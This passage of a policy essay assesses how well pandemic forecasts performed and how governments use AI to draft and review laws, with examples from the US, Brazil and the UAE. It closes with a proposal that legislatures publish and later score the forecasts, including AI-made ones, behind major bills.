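The best public example of such a comparison is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started in 2020 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Every week, teams submitted forecasts of deaths in a common format before anyone knew the outcomes. Estee Cramer and colleagues later evaluated 27 of the models against a naive baseline, which predicted that weekly deaths would stay at the last week's level. About two-thirds of the models beat the baseline, and an ensemble of the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as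 errors one week ahead.

A third of these models therefore did no better than a rule anyone could apply in seconds, although experts had built them for this task. A governor who picked a model because its creators came from a famous university could easily have picked a bad one, and nobody could have warned the governor before the Hub published scores.

Pandemic scenarios had a different purpose, but many people judged them as forecasts. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 could kill 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour. Governments then closed schools and businesses and people stayed at home, partly because of the estimates, so those conditions never came about. Critics later cited the figures as failed predictions, but the actual death tolls can't show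 whether the estimates were right or wrong.

Researchers can still test scenarios to some extent. A separate US project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked several teams to project outcomes under the same sets of conditions. Its researchers later scored the projections for scenarios whose assumptions had come close to reality. A legislature could test conditional forecasts in the same way if it wrote down the conditions precisely enough.

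### AI in lawmaking and rulemaking

Governments have so far used AI mostly to read and write legal text. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law on water meters without knowing that a councillor had written it with ChatGPT. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that a US government AI tool had reviewed more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, looking for rules that no statute required. Such tools can make serious mistakes, but a lawyer can immediately check their work against the statute, which isn't possible with a forecast of a rule's effects.

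The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025, it announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. The plan includes a database that links laws to court judgments and government services and tracks their effects on society, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet* says the system will speed up lawmaking by up to 70% and that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office will run it. The General Secretariat of the Cabinet (2025) presented the plan to more than 120 officials that May.

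Nineteen months after the announcement, the system was still in development. Al Bayan (2026) reported on November 20 that the government hoped to make it available to lawmakers and legal specialists in 2027. Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister in charge, said the system would find gaps in the law, assess laws' effects in real time and propose drafts for specialists to review. A new federal decree-law also requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

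The 70% target is for speed, which can also lead a government to make mistakes faster. Tracking laws after they pass could be the most valuable part of the plan if officials record beforehand what they expect each law to do. Even then, real-time data on what happened after a law took effect would not show what would have happened without it.

SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former officials have warned that US courts may overturn actions linked to AI in rulemaking. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. The case law supports these concerns. An agency that relied on a language model's forecast would have to disclose the forecast's assumptions and answer objections to them. Even if it published everything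 that went into the forecast, it couldn't fully explain why the answer was, for example, 63% rather than 45%.

Officials may also trust a forecast too much. *Misunderstanding Models* (2010) argues that policymakers tend to treat environmental models as "answer machines" when they should use them to explore what is uncertain. Officials are probably more likely to make this mistake when a chatbot gives them the forecast in fluent English.

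In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and keep humans accountable. People affected by the decisions must have a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

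These duties clearly suit a system that helps decide individual benefits claims, but they may not cover a forecast behind a regulation, because an agency can describe the forecast as one input among many rather than a principal basis for the rule. The memorandum also doesn't bind Congress or the courts, so a congressional committee could use a forecast from a system that an agency would have to stop using.

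### Free choice or a public record

Some people would leave elected bodies free to use any forecast. Laws often rest more on values than on predictions. For example, a legislator may support a ban on child labour whatever its effect on economic growth. A duty to score forecasts could also push legislators towards goals that are easy to measure. In an emergency, they may have nothing better than an untested model, as in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

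These are good arguments against letting judges exclude forecasts from a legislature. They are much weaker against making legislators publish the forecasts they use, because publication doesn't stop anyone from voting for a bill. The argument that voters can punish mistakes supports publication, since voters can't judge a prediction they never saw. Some legislators would respond to a publication requirement by avoiding numbers altogether. The committee's report could then state that it had no forecast of the bill's effects, which opponents could cite against the bill.

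For major bills, the committee should publish forecasts of a few measurable outcomes, with and without the law, along with the dates and data sources that will be used to check them. If an AI made the forecast, the committee should also publish the prompts, runs and model version. An independent office should later score the forecast that matches what the legislature did, and explain how it estimated what would have happened otherwise. A bad score shouldn't invalidate the law, because that would give opponents a reason to sue over every missed target and committees a reason to publish ranges too wide to be wrong.

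Small differences in accuracy would take years to detect. Detecting a gap of 0.01 in Brier score takes about 800 forecasts. A legislature that passed 50 major bills a year, with four yes-or-no forecasts each, would need four years to collect that many, and many of the outcomes would come years later. Large errors would show up much sooner.

Legislators might also benefit from making some forecasts themselves. Harford thinks people get much of a forecast's value from producing it, and miss that value if they just ask a machine. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Committee members could each write down a probability before they see the AI's, and the office could score their forecasts as well as the AI's.

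A review date would give these scores a practical use. If a law expires after six years unless the legislature renews it, then before voting again, members can compare what they expected with what happened.
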